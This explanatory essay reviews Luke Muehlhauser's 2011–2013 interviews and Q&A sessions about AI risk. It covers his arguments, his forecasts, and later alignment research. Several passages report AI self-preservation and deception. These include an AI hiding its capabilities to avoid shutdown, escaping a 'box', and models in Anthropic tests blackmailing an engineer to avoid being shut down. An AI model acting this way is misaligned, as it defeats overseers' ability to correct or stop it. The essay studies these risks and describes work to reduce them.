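# Luke Muehlhauser's public question sessions and interviews as Singularity Institute director, 2011–2013

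## Who questioned Muehlhauser, when and in what settings?

Luke Muehlhauser was Executive Director of the Singularity Institute, a small research charity in the San Francisco Bay Area, from November 2011 until mid-2015. The Institute's staff expected someone to eventually build machines better than humans at almost every mental task. They thought such machines could wipe out humanity unless researchers first worked out how to make them safe. During his first two years as director, and once shortly before, Muehlhauser took questions about these beliefs from colleagues, supporters, strangers and critics. Many of his answers survive in writing, though the records vary in quality.

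### The Institute and its vocabulary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Institute in 2000. From 2006 to 2012 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it then sold the conference to Singularity University and, in 2013, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute was tiny when Muehlhauser joined. In September 2011 he said that it had eight full-time staff, four of them researchers, and that supporting them cost $368,000 a year.

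Yudkowsky had also written hundreds of essays on how to reason well, which led to LessWrong, a group blog whose readers study how to form truer beliefs and make better decisions. Muehlhauser called that community an indispensable source of money and people for the Institute. His questioners on LessWrong were therefore largely his own backers, but they still asked tough questions.

Some terms recur in all the sessions. Muehlhauser told an interviewer for the Institute, now MIRI, that researchers use "machine intelligence" to mean only a machine that is good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in many kinds of environment. The definition doesn't include consciousness. Superhuman AI is a machine that does this better than people. Human-level AI roughly matches people across many kinds of task, and its arrival is the event most forecasting surveys cover.

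An intelligence explosion is a possible process in which a machine good enough at AI research designs a better machine, which designs a still better one, and capability soon far exceeds the human level. On Reddit, a site of user-run discussion boards, Muehlhauser traced the idea to a 1959 IBM report by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing.

This was also what the Institute meant by "the singularity". The word caused a good deal of confusion because the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had made it famous as a name for accelerating change, the tendency of technology in general to advance faster and faster. When a Reddit user asked about the divide between the two camps, Muehlhauser called it a matter of word choice and said the Institute agreed with Kurzweil on some things. But he added that its researchers were agnostic about Moore's law (the regular doubling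 of the number of transistors on a chip) and less confident that exponential trends would last. He thought progress might even slow down because of the world's financial troubles. Technology could advance slowly for decades and an intelligence explosion could still follow if somebody found the right software, so an objection to Kurzweil's trends does not by itself count against Muehlhauser's view.

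The Institute used "Friendly AI" to mean both superhuman AI whose goals make it benefit humanity and the research meant to achieve it. Much of that research concerned the utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. An agent with such a rule tries to get the highest score it can. For this rule, the Institute favoured coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to give AI the goals people would have if they knew more and reasoned better. Muehlhauser used his own diet to explain why people's goals should be extrapolated. He wanted to eat salty food all day, but he wished he didn't, and he did not want an AI to act on the craving.

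An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of humanity's future. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's processing on a computer. Differential intellectual progress means advancing the knowledge that reduces risk faster than the knowledge that increases it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Muehlhauser's version also covered mathematics and philosophy, because he thought a good outcome depended on solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone built the machine.

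### From visiting fellow to director

Muehlhauser said he grew up an enthusiastic evangelical Christian and lost his faith after learning some things about the historical Jesus, science and philosophy. It disturbed him that he had believed something so wrong so confidently, and this led him to study rationality. He stopped trusting his intuitions and began reading about the ways human brains go astray, such as confirmation bias, and about the mathematics of correct reasoning.

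That interest led him to LessWrong, where his articles became popular and brought him to the Institute's attention. He was living in Los Angeles and assumed he was not special enough to apply even for an unpaid visiting fellowship. Louie Helm, a former fellow, had to persuade him over Skype to apply. He moved to the Bay Area in April 2011. Over the next few months he helped organise and teach a one-week rationality camp for about twenty people, wrote an FAQ on the intelligence explosion and spent more than a hundred hours leading the drafting of the Institute's first strategic plan. The board hired him as a research fellow on 1 September and made him Executive Director in November. Muehlhauser says in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he went from first contact to Executive Director within nine months. At least one LessWrong reader thought such a quick rise might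 look bad.

The vacancy arose because Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, was starting a personalised medicine company and had given up his salary. Muehlhauser said in 2011 that somebody had to run the Institute and that he was the favourite choice. In his leaving letter, *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) recalled that he had been reluctant to give up research when the board asked him. This fits what he told LessWrong readers at the time, that his promotion had set back the research team.

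### A colleague's interview and two rounds on LessWrong

The earliest session was a long text interview of about thirty questions, which the Institute published on 15 September 2011, two weeks after the board hired Muehlhauser as a researcher. The interviewer, Michael Anissimov, handled the Institute's media work, so one employee was questioning another for the organisation's own website. Anissimov raised some standard objections, such as why nobody could simply pull the plug on a dangerous machine, but he did not press Muehlhauser on his answers. The interview is most useful for its plain explanations. Muehlhauser went through the fields he thought relevant to Friendly AI one at a time, from neuroscience and game theory to metaethics, and listed open problems in each of the main areas.

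The copy now on MIRI's website differs slightly from the 2011 text. Somebody has replaced the Institute's old name with the new one, so Anissimov appears to ask about a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2010, a few years before the Institute took that name. The old abbreviation, SIAI, remains in the exchange about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The replacement doesn't affect the arguments, but quotations from this copy may not match the 2011 wording.

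Within hours of becoming director, on 7 November 2011, Muehlhauser invited LessWrong readers to question him, as Yudkowsky had done two years earlier. He asked readers to post one question per comment, so that votes would show which questions they cared about, and to keep each question to a paragraph. Voting stayed open for seven days. He said he would generally answer the questions with the most votes but skip some, and would favour questions about the Institute as an organisation over those about technical research. He answered a question about his own reading habits in the comments instead.

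Voting brought to the top awkward subjects that a director choosing his own topics might have avoided, such as staff turnover and the perceived lack of rigour in the Institute's work. Only four people asked the first seven questions Muehlhauser answered, and one of them, a reader called JoshuaZ, asked three. Because the rules favoured organisational questions, LessWrong readers mostly heard him talk about money, staffing and publication, although they were the audience best able to argue with him about the technical case.

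Several readers had begged Muehlhauser not to use video. Yudkowsky's session had appeared as about thirty separate clips, which one reader called the most horribly designed thing he had seen anyone do on the site. Muehlhauser made a single recording and posted it on 10 December under his username, lukeprog (2011), with an audio file and a transcript with each question above its answer.

The post drew 124 comments. The top reply came from a reader who had voted for the question about rigour and felt that Muehlhauser had missed its point. The longest argument was about grammar. Muehlhauser kept writing "at Singularity Institute", without "the", and a reader called komponisto told him that this made the organisation sound like a scam. Other readers called the complaint pedantic, and they voted one of Muehlhauser's replies down to minus 22. Muehlhauser eventually agreed to try to include the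 article, and someone donated $50 to reward him for changing his mind so quickly.

When he conceded, he also mentioned that he did not read most LessWrong comments, because plenty of people were reading comments and not enough were writing research papers. If an objection in these threads has no reply from him, he may have had no answer, or he may never have seen it.

A little over a month after the first call for questions, Muehlhauser opened a second on the same terms, saying the Institute had a lot of "catching up" to do on transparency. Readers could repeat questions he hadn't answered the first time. He published his answers in January 2012, in text only, and gave fewer of them because he had run out of time to prepare more. Readers asked what the Institute did, what it would do if human-level AI turned out to be ten years away, and about budgets and dates. In response to the question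 about dates, he put a slightly different question, taken from an Oxford survey, to some of the Institute's staff and printed five sets of replies without names. Those figures are evidence of what people at the Institute thought, but nobody can safely attribute any one of them to him.

### The podcast and Reddit

That same month, on 16 January 2012, Nikola Danaylov published a 56-minute interview with Muehlhauser on his podcast, *Singularity 1 on 1*. It was Muehlhauser's first long conversation with an outsider, at least among the sessions covered here. Danaylov (2012), in *Luke Muehlhauser*, wrote that they discussed the Institute's mission, humanity's chances of surviving the singularity, and common criticisms, including the jibe that the whole idea is a "rapture of the nerds". His page has the recording, this summary and one favourite quotation, but no transcript. In the quotation, Muehlhauser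 said that superhuman AI was coming this century and would by default be a disaster, and he asked for donations and research help. The quotation doesn't include his reasoning, so the written sessions are better evidence of his argument.

Wired's British site also quoted him in May 2012, in a short article on the dangers of AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Short article on AI in UK online Wired* said the article was probably the best press the Institute had received so far, partly because the journalist had presented the claims without arguing with them. IEET published another interview, *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Evil & Against Humans?*, on 30 August 2012, which started from fictional robot uprisings.

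By far the largest audience was on Reddit. In August 2012 Muehlhauser, who by then called himself CEO, held an "ask me anything" session on r/Futurology, a forum about the future. He set no rules about subject or length. Anyone with an account could post a question, and users voted questions and answers up or down. The archived copy lists 2,134 comments, including 95 responses from him. People asked about Asimov's laws, *The Terminator*, nanobots, sex robots, which degree to take and whether they would live to see the singularity. Users who had never heard of the Institute's arguments and people who had followed his writing for years both raised some of the sharpest objections.

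Muehlhauser's answers were short, often a sentence or two and a link. The links are missing from the archive, and many replies have lost their argument as a result. Asked to explain his favourite mathematical problem in Friendly AI, he replied that he had no favourite but that "here is one of them", and the reply no longer shows which one he meant. Some text is missing too. When a user doubted whether anyone knew enough about the brain to say that it proves general intelligence can run on information processing, Muehlhauser's response is now blank. The date field is also blank, but the content is consistent with August: one user mentions pictures from the Mars rover Curiosity, which landed that month, and Muehlhauser advertises a Summit for the coming October. A blog called Afflictor reprinted a couple of exchanges from the session, but not the full text.

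### The recorded argument of October 2013

In the last session, on 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met with three people who doubted their strategy. Holden Karnofsky was co-CEO of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Karnofsky opened by saying he had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, yet he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

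This conversation was the toughest examination of the Institute's ideas in the series, because Steinhardt and Amodei had technical training and kept returning to the same point until the disagreement was clear. Nobody voted on the questions, and nobody could answer one with just a link. The participants edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity, brevity and privacy before MIRI (2014) released it, and it still runs to 62 pages.

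More people worked on the shorter summary of the disagreements that MIRI (2014) published alongside it. Steinhardt wrote a draft, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views badly and supplied his own versions. Muehlhauser then circulated the text, and the group dropped a couple of points because they could not agree on how to phrase them. The final version lists twelve disagreements, which all five accepted as fair. Yudkowsky speaks for the Institute in every one, and Muehlhauser is not named in any of them.

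Muehlhauser did not always agree with Yudkowsky, so Yudkowsky's views cannot reliably fill the gap. In the transcript, Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky's expectations were concentrated on certain developments while his own were more spread out, and that they had come to favour technical research for somewhat different reasons.

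## Why did he say superhuman AI would be disastrous by default?

Muehlhauser put the danger most briefly in a line that Danaylov picked out from their podcast interview: "By default, it will be disastrous for humanity." He meant that disaster would follow unless people deliberately worked to prevent it. He did not expect the machines to be malicious, and he thought a Friendly AI could cure diseases and even make people immortal.

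Muehlhauser gave his reasons over several sessions, and some of them in a later io9 interview with George Dvorsky, *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won’t kill us?* The interview is undated, but it calls *Her* Spike Jonze's latest film, so it probably appeared in the winter of 2013–14.

### The argument in five steps

1. **Brains show that intelligence is information processing.** On Reddit, Muehlhauser said cognitive scientists agree that whatever lets people achieve goals in many environments works by processing information. That processing could also run on silicon.

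2. **Machines can do it faster and at larger scale.** In the 2011 interview on MIRI's website, he said that meat was just the first platform for intelligence that evolution happened to produce. Signals in a machine could travel at light speed, and the machine could be as big as a warehouse. Programs had already overtaken people at hundreds of narrow tasks, from chess to reading road signs.

3. **An AI pursues the goals it has, whatever its makers intended.** Muehlhauser's way of putting this was that an AI is math and does exactly what the math says. More intelligence makes it better at reaching its goals without making the goals any better.

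4. **Human values are complex and hard to state exactly.** What people want is a very specific set of things among a vast number of possible motivations. A goal that somebody writes down without solving this problem will almost certainly be a different one.

5. **Almost any other goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and take resources.** A machine can't do much once somebody has switched it off, and most projects go better with more matter and energy. People could interfere, and they also use resources. In a line Muehlhauser quoted to a Reddit user, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

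Another user took this to mean that *The Matrix* was realistic. Muehlhauser replied that using humans as batteries was a terrible idea, and that an AI would do much better to destroy the human threat and build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy. He also did not expect a war like the one in *The Terminator*, because an AI that did its own science could engineer an airborne virus and kill everyone before they could resist.

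The argument depends mostly on the claim that human values are hard to build into an AI. If good goals were easy to install, an AI that protected itself and gathered resources would do so on people's behalf.

### An AI told to maximize pleasure

In 2011, Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI whose makers tell it to maximize pleasure. It might turn most of the Earth's resources into computing machinery, killing everyone in the process. It could then fill the solar system with as many small digital minds as possible, each running the most pleasurable experience over and over. People also value novelty and exploration, but the AI's makers left those out of the goal. He added that the AI would not stop halfway and "realize", as a human might, that its makers had meant something else.

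In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) extended the example by imagining an unstoppable genie that gives you fifty years to supply a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. They thought a superhuman AI would be much like this genie, immensely powerful and completely literal.

Defining pleasure more carefully doesn't help. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. An AI using that definition could use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to everything people feel, or rewire their brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt best. If the definition covered any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the AI could build trillions of tiny minds and maximize each one's reward signal.

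Other simple goals have similar problems. An AI that minimized suffering could painlessly kill everyone. An AI that maximized the satisfaction of desires would have to deal with people whose desires are inconsistent or conflict with those of others, and it might be easier to change those desires than to satisfy them.

Muehlhauser and Helm called such cases "intuition pumps" and admitted they could not predict exactly what a pleasure-maximizing machine would do. The cases are a good argument against giving a very powerful machine a one-line goal, but they give much less reason to think that anyone would build a machine that way.

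### Extrapolating what people want

Muehlhauser favored coherent extrapolated volition over a short formula. He wanted to give the AI a process for learning what its ultimate values should be before it started reshaping the world, an approach called indirect normativity. He did not want it to serve the values of Exxon Mobil or the US government, or even whatever humanity might vote for in 2050. He told io9 that he shuddered to think what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and given it their most progressive values. He felt similarly about programming in today's values.

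This would take several stages. Brains do not seem to contain a consistent set of preferences, so researchers would first have to derive one, perhaps with the methods economists use to infer what people want from what they do. An algorithm would then extrapolate from those preferences. Researchers would also have to reconcile the results for different people somehow and build them into the AI's goals.

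A Reddit user who had followed Muehlhauser for about four years said this kind of Friendly AI looked impossible, because human values vary too much to form a coherent whole and the smallest error could be fatal. The user therefore could not support research into strong AI. Muehlhauser replied, "Good," because that research was already outpacing work on safety. He conceded that this kind of Friendly AI might be incoherent and therefore impossible, but said nobody would know without trying. He added that life had also looked mysterious for thousands of years until a sudden breakthrough.

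The comparison with life gives hope that a baffling problem can be solved, but no reason to expect people's values to converge. In 2011 Muehlhauser himself had listed it as an open question whether even two people's extrapolated values would converge. If they don't, an AI following this proposal would have no single answer to act on.

He also told a Reddit user that research could improve the odds of an AI staying friendly, but that nobody could guarantee it 100%. An AI's utility function refers to things in its picture of the world, and that picture may change as the AI learns more. To take an invented example, an AI told to protect people's souls would have to reinterpret its goal if it concluded that souls don't exist.

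### Cheap copies and the race to build

Several Reddit users objected that faster computers would not produce AI, because somebody still had to write the software. Muehlhauser agreed, but said this made things worse. If the software took longer than the hardware, huge amounts of cheap computing power would be available by the time somebody worked it out. The AI could then make a billion copies of itself and "almost literally overnight" achieve more than the whole human population could.

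In his io9 interview, he called this surplus a computing overhang, quoting a paper he had written with Nick Bostrom, apparently *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which he announced on MIRI's blog. He expected a fast transition because of this overhang and because AI could improve itself. He thought people might learn to control a self-improving AI if they had fifty years to tinker and make mistakes, but that they probably wouldn't have that long. In his December 2011 video, he had already told LessWrong readers that nobody could try an intelligence explosion and see how it turned out.

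The overhang argument depends on the first human-level software needing only a small share of the computing power available at the time. If it needed most of the world's largest computer, few other computers could run copies, and people would have more time to react. Muehlhauser's doubts about Moore's law are another reason for caution about the argument, because the surplus computing power depends on hardware continuing to improve while the software lags behind.

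He did not expect developers to wait for a solution. When a Reddit user asked how likely an organisation such as Google was to build superhuman AI on purpose before anyone could make it safe, he called that "the default outcome", though he said the builder might instead be the National Security Agency (NSA), China or the finance industry. Companies would profit from being first, and for governments such an AI would be a weapon of mass destruction that gave its first owner a huge advantage.

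Muehlhauser said humanity spent more than 10,000 times as much each year on lipstick research as on Friendly AI. When one user suggested asking the military for money, he thought that could backfire. If the Institute convinced the NSA or the US military that $2 trillion could produce general AI within a couple of decades, the government might spend it and ignore safety to beat China.

These incentives are why he thought disaster was likely. He told io9 he was "pretty pessimistic". He thought controlling superhuman AI would be much harder than dealing with global warming or the risks of synthetic biology, and he did not think civilization was becoming competent fast enough.

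### Objections and his replies

Muehlhauser told io9 that a system's capability is roughly independent of its goals, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be good. People could build a very smart machine to raise Shell's share price, filter spam or make paperclips, and making it smarter would only make it better at that job. He allowed for some exceptions but did not want to risk the planet on them. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had pointed out that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this pattern may come from human brains and societies, and is weak evidence about machines.

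Muehlhauser gave Anissimov two answers to the suggestion that people could just unplug a dangerous AI. The first was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see that it had to avoid being turned off, so it would hide how intelligent and dangerous it was. The bigger problem, he said, was that other teams would be only months or years behind, and nobody could unplug every dangerous AI "until the end of time". This second problem would remain even if the AI hid nothing. He therefore concluded that people would need a Friendly AI to protect them from the others. When a Reddit user imagined an AI that blocked rival projects but refused to go any further, Muehlhauser said he would be "pretty damn happy with that".

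Muehlhauser told io9 that keeping an AI off the internet, or "boxing" it, would be important while researchers were developing Friendly AI. But he said the next five projects might not do this, especially if an unboxed AI could make its owners billions on the stock market. Boxing also pits human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and he did not expect humans to win forever. He still thought boxing was worth researching.

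Muehlhauser argued that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not make superhuman AI safe. The laws require robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. He pointed out that Asimov wrote his stories to show how the laws go wrong. Rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation, and even a single rule against harm doesn't help when every available action harms somebody. Muehlhauser also thought a machine much smarter than people would eventually find a way around any constraint, so its goals had to match theirs.

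In his Chinese Room thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but uses a rulebook to produce sensible Chinese answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Without trying to refute him, Muehlhauser said that a machine could reshape the world without consciousness or understanding in Searle's sense, just as a chess program can win without them. The risk argument only requires a machine that is good at achieving its goals.

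One Reddit user worried about the people who would control AI, such as a company that released it too early or a military that used it to destroy other nations. Muehlhauser called the first a very serious problem and the second a big one, and he told someone else that superhuman AI built by a major state was unlikely to benefit humanity. But he said the real problem was that people can't tell an AI exactly what their values are, partly because they don't know them in enough detail. That answer is adequate only while nobody can control the AI. If researchers learned to give an AI any goal they chose, its owners' intentions would matter a great deal, and a government could decline to use coherent extrapolated volition.

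### Can people simply explain what they want?

A Reddit user asked how to translate a problem into a language an AI would understand. Muehlhauser answered that if the AI is smart enough, "you explain what you want to the AI" as you would to a very smart human. This seems to contradict his claim that people must turn their values into precise mathematics.

The two claims are compatible if understanding a goal differs from adopting it. A superhuman AI could understand a request perfectly and still ignore it. Explaining a wish works only if the AI already has the goal of doing what people mean, and Muehlhauser thought giving it that goal was the hard part. His answer makes sense if he was picturing an AI that was already friendly, though he didn't say so.

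The distinction weakens the comparison with a literal-minded genie. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that the genie recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values. A machine that can follow an ordinary explanation doesn't have this limitation, so its makers may not need to write out human values in full. They could instead try to make it care about what they mean, which is close to the indirect approach Muehlhauser favoured.

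Anthropic now does something like this with its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as training on a set of staged dilemmas 28 times larger.

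The team also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues recognized that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that remembered it better also did better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had partly adopted it. But they still answered questions about what "Claude" thinks differently from questions about what "you" think.

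Developers can improve an AI's behaviour with ordinary prose, which Muehlhauser's talk of exact mathematics gave little reason to expect. His worry about adoption has held up better, because an AI could know the right answer and still behave wrongly. A 3% failure rate is good progress in a test but would be alarming in a machine that nobody could stop.

The blackmail also looks like the self-protection he predicted. In one example, the model's written reasoning was that a shutdown would prevent it from serving its goal. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the models were treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaving like the AIs in science fiction. If so, the blackmail was at least partly imitation, which makes it weaker evidence that almost any goal leads an AI to protect itself.

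### Safety and opaque networks

In 2011 Muehlhauser said a safe AI would need a decision mechanism clear enough for people to test mathematically. That probably meant using decision theory, the formal study of how to choose well, rather than "a relatively opaque neural nets mechanism". Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a future AI with a utility function over states of the world, not the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learn by seeking reward.

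Claude is a neural network trained partly by reinforcement learning, and its makers cannot determine its goals from a formula. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that his team at Anthropic had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of such networks by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. Over the past year, the team has moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Smith and co-authors reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

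Lindsey also worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Researchers can inspect a network's internal activity instead, and Lindsey's team is working on that, but this is still far from the mathematical test Muehlhauser wanted.

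Opaque systems have nevertheless behaved better than his argument might suggest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", meaning that their goals and behaviour are mostly what people would want, but he remained very worried about future models. Muehlhauser's prediction was about machines that people could no longer correct, so good behaviour from weaker ones doesn't settle it. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, and that the problem of aligning superintelligent ones was still unsolved.

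## When did he expect superhuman AI, and how do his forecasts look now?

Muehlhauser thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. Several users asked him for a date in the August 2012 Reddit session, and he gave them all much the same answer. His estimate covered a wide range of years, with the most likely around 2060. He added that many people in AI expected it sooner, including Rich Sutton, who wrote a well-known book on reinforcement learning.

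### What the 2060 figure means

He told one user he was 50% confident that AI would arrive between 2025 and 2090, assuming no global catastrophe, such as a supervirus, came first. The user's question has disappeared, so it is hard to tell what he meant by "AI". The range may have been for human-level AI, since his next line gives 2060 for "superhuman AI".

2060 is a mode, the single most likely year. When a forecast is spread over a century, even the most likely year may have only a 1% or 2% chance. A median is the year by which the total chance reaches 50%. A 50% interval is a range of years that contains half the probability, and the other half covers arrival before the range, after it, or never.

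Muehlhauser did not say how he divided that other half. If he put 5% before 2025, the total would reach only 55% by 2090, and most of the range's probability would fall before the median. If he put 20% there, the total would reach 70% and the median would come sooner. So the two figures do not determine a median, even if both are about the same kind of machine.

His figures do limit how early the median could be, if we also assume that the chance per year never fell before the peak in 2060. The median is earliest if every year from 2012 to 2060 is equally likely. Thirty-five of those years are inside the range, so each can have at most a 1.4% chance, and the total doesn't reach 50% until about 2047. On the same assumption, he gave AI less than a one-in-four chance of arriving before 2028.

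### The odds for a man in his early thirties

A healthy non-smoker in his early thirties asked for the "Vegas Odds" that he would live to experience a singularity and escape death. Muehlhauser replied, "Maybe 30%." He said the odds were hard to estimate because nobody knew when superhuman AI would come or what catastrophes might happen before then.

Such a figure is the product of the chances that civilization avoids a catastrophe, that AI arrives within a normal lifespan, and that the man is alive when it does. As an invented example, suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives by 2065, when he would be about 85, and a 75% chance that he is still alive then. The result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30%.

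The 30% is only his chance of living until the singularity. To escape death, he also needs the AI to be good for people and to find a way of keeping him alive. If the chance of both were 20%, his chance of escaping death would be 6%.

It is unclear whether Muehlhauser's 30% included this last step. The man had asked about it, but the difficulties Muehlhauser mentioned were all about reaching the singularity, and he then warned that by default it would go very badly. Elsewhere in the session he said that he didn't expect it to go well, and that people would probably never be able to back up their brains because humanity would keep neglecting safety research. If the 30% did include escaping death, he must have given AI at least a 30% chance of going well, and a good deal more after allowing for catastrophes and ordinary deaths. That doesn't fit his other statements, so he probably meant only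 the chance of living to see the singularity.

### The Oxford survey

When a LessWrong reader asked for predictions in January 2012, Muehlhauser cited a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's future. The median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI were 2028, 2050 and 2150. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level AI as a machine that could take over almost any mental work people do, even work that calls for social skills, common sense or creativity in science. Sandberg and Bostrom told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

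The respondents were 35 people at the institute's conference on machine intelligence in January 2011, about 41% of those who could have replied. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from business and other academic fields, including physics and literature. Their dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI varied widely, with the middle half falling between 2040 and 2080 and one at 3050. The medians leave out five respondents, two who thought human-level AI impossible and three who put its eventual chance between 50% and 90%.

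Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt". AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014) suggests the dates may have been too early, since people who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to attend a conference about it.

Some AI researchers were even more optimistic. Alexander Kruel put a similar question to researchers in 2011 and 2012, and twenty of them gave full answers. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. This supports Muehlhauser's remark that many AI people expected it sooner, but Kruel asked only about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which could still be bad at other work such as nursing or negotiation.

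### The route he expected

Muehlhauser predicted that AI would arrive long before whole brain emulation, though he said there was no consensus on this. There was none at the Oxford conference either. Of the 32 people who answered a question about the first human-level machine, eight expected it to be extremely close to a biological brain, twelve expected a design inspired by the brain, and twelve expected something completely artificial.

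He thought one likely path was "kluge AI", a mass of narrow systems joined together with some brain-inspired algorithms and lots of machine learning. He thought "transparent Bayesian AI", which would reason with explicit probabilities towards a goal its makers could inspect, might also arrive before brain emulation. He told the user to ask him again in 15 years, in 2027.

Another user asked why nobody was evolving an AI in a simulated world. Muehlhauser replied that people were trying, but that with the technology of the day even a supercomputer the size of the moon might not be enough. Emulation had barely started, and nobody had yet managed it even for *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, though he thought it would take less than seven years if the researcher David Dalrymple got funding to do it.

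Muehlhauser was not very interested in neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. He called them a very general technique that by themselves gave little insight into how to build general intelligence. A user then asked about AI researcher Itamar Arel's claim that general AI was achievable within ten years through deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Muehlhauser liked some of Arel's work but called the claim "almost certainly untrue".

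Nobody had built general AI by August 2022, ten years after the Reddit session, so Muehlhauser was right to doubt Arel's ten-year timeline. But Arel was closer to right about the method, since today's leading AI models are based on deep learning.

The kluge prediction was partly right. Today's systems rely heavily on machine learning, and many call on separate tools, such as search engines. But Muehlhauser had pictured many narrow systems joined together, and today's systems are usually built around one large network that has learned to translate, write programs and answer questions. His remark about neural networks is still literally true, because researchers also needed the right design, vast amounts of text and enormous computing power, but it was a poor guide to where progress would come from.

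His prediction about brain emulation looks good. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI already does a great deal of intellectual work.

He also predicted that people would start taking AI seriously when armies had fully autonomous battlefield robots or a machine could pass for human in a face-to-face Turing test. Public interest instead surged after late 2022, when anyone could talk to a capable chatbot on a screen.

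### His later review of the evidence

After leaving MIRI, Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015), written for its work on AI risk, he reviewed the forecasts he had been following since 2011 and answered the title's question with "Very little."

This time he defined the AI he meant as a machine that could do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as a median-skilled worker. It would need no more than six months' training for each job and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as the worker. He was 70% confident that it would arrive in something like 10 to 120 years, or between about 2025 and 2135. He called the estimate unstable and said that if he forgot it and somebody asked again, he might well say 15 to 90 years.

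The new range is wider than the one he gave on Reddit, but he hadn't necessarily become less certain. The new range is a 70% interval and the Reddit one was a 50% interval, so it would be wider even if his forecast hadn't changed. He may also have been forecasting a different kind of AI.

He thought only one survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's poll of the 100 most cited living AI scientists, had avoided the worst sampling problems. The scientists' median year for a 50% chance was also 2050. But Muehlhauser noticed that the typical date in forecasts collected over the years seemed to get about a year later every year. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident.

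He gave little weight to the other common method, which estimates how much computing the human brain does and when a computer that powerful will be affordable. Estimates of the brain's computing differed by many orders of magnitude, and the method could not predict when anyone would write the software. Its results agreed quite well with the surveys, but he did not count the agreement as independent support because the surveyed experts had probably seen the same hardware forecasts.

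He also doubted that forecasters' stated reasons had much to do with the dates they gave. When he convinced people that part of their reasoning was wrong, their overall estimates rarely changed. He admitted that this might be true of his own forecasts too.

In the review, Muehlhauser said he could "confidently predict" that no machine able to do 95% of occupations would exist within ten years, partly because AI lacked abilities such as hierarchical planning and long-term memory. The ten years ended in October 2025 without such a machine, so he was right. The prediction was fairly safe under this definition, because many occupations require physical as well as mental ability.

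He was less sure about the pace of progress. In May 2013 he had listed events that could upset any forecast, including AI becoming profitable enough to attract much more investment. In the review he wrote that this might already have been happening when he made the list. Companies had started to earn money from small improvements, which gave them a reason to fund more research. A forecast based on AI's slow progress with little funding would then give too late a date.

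### Forecasts in late 2026

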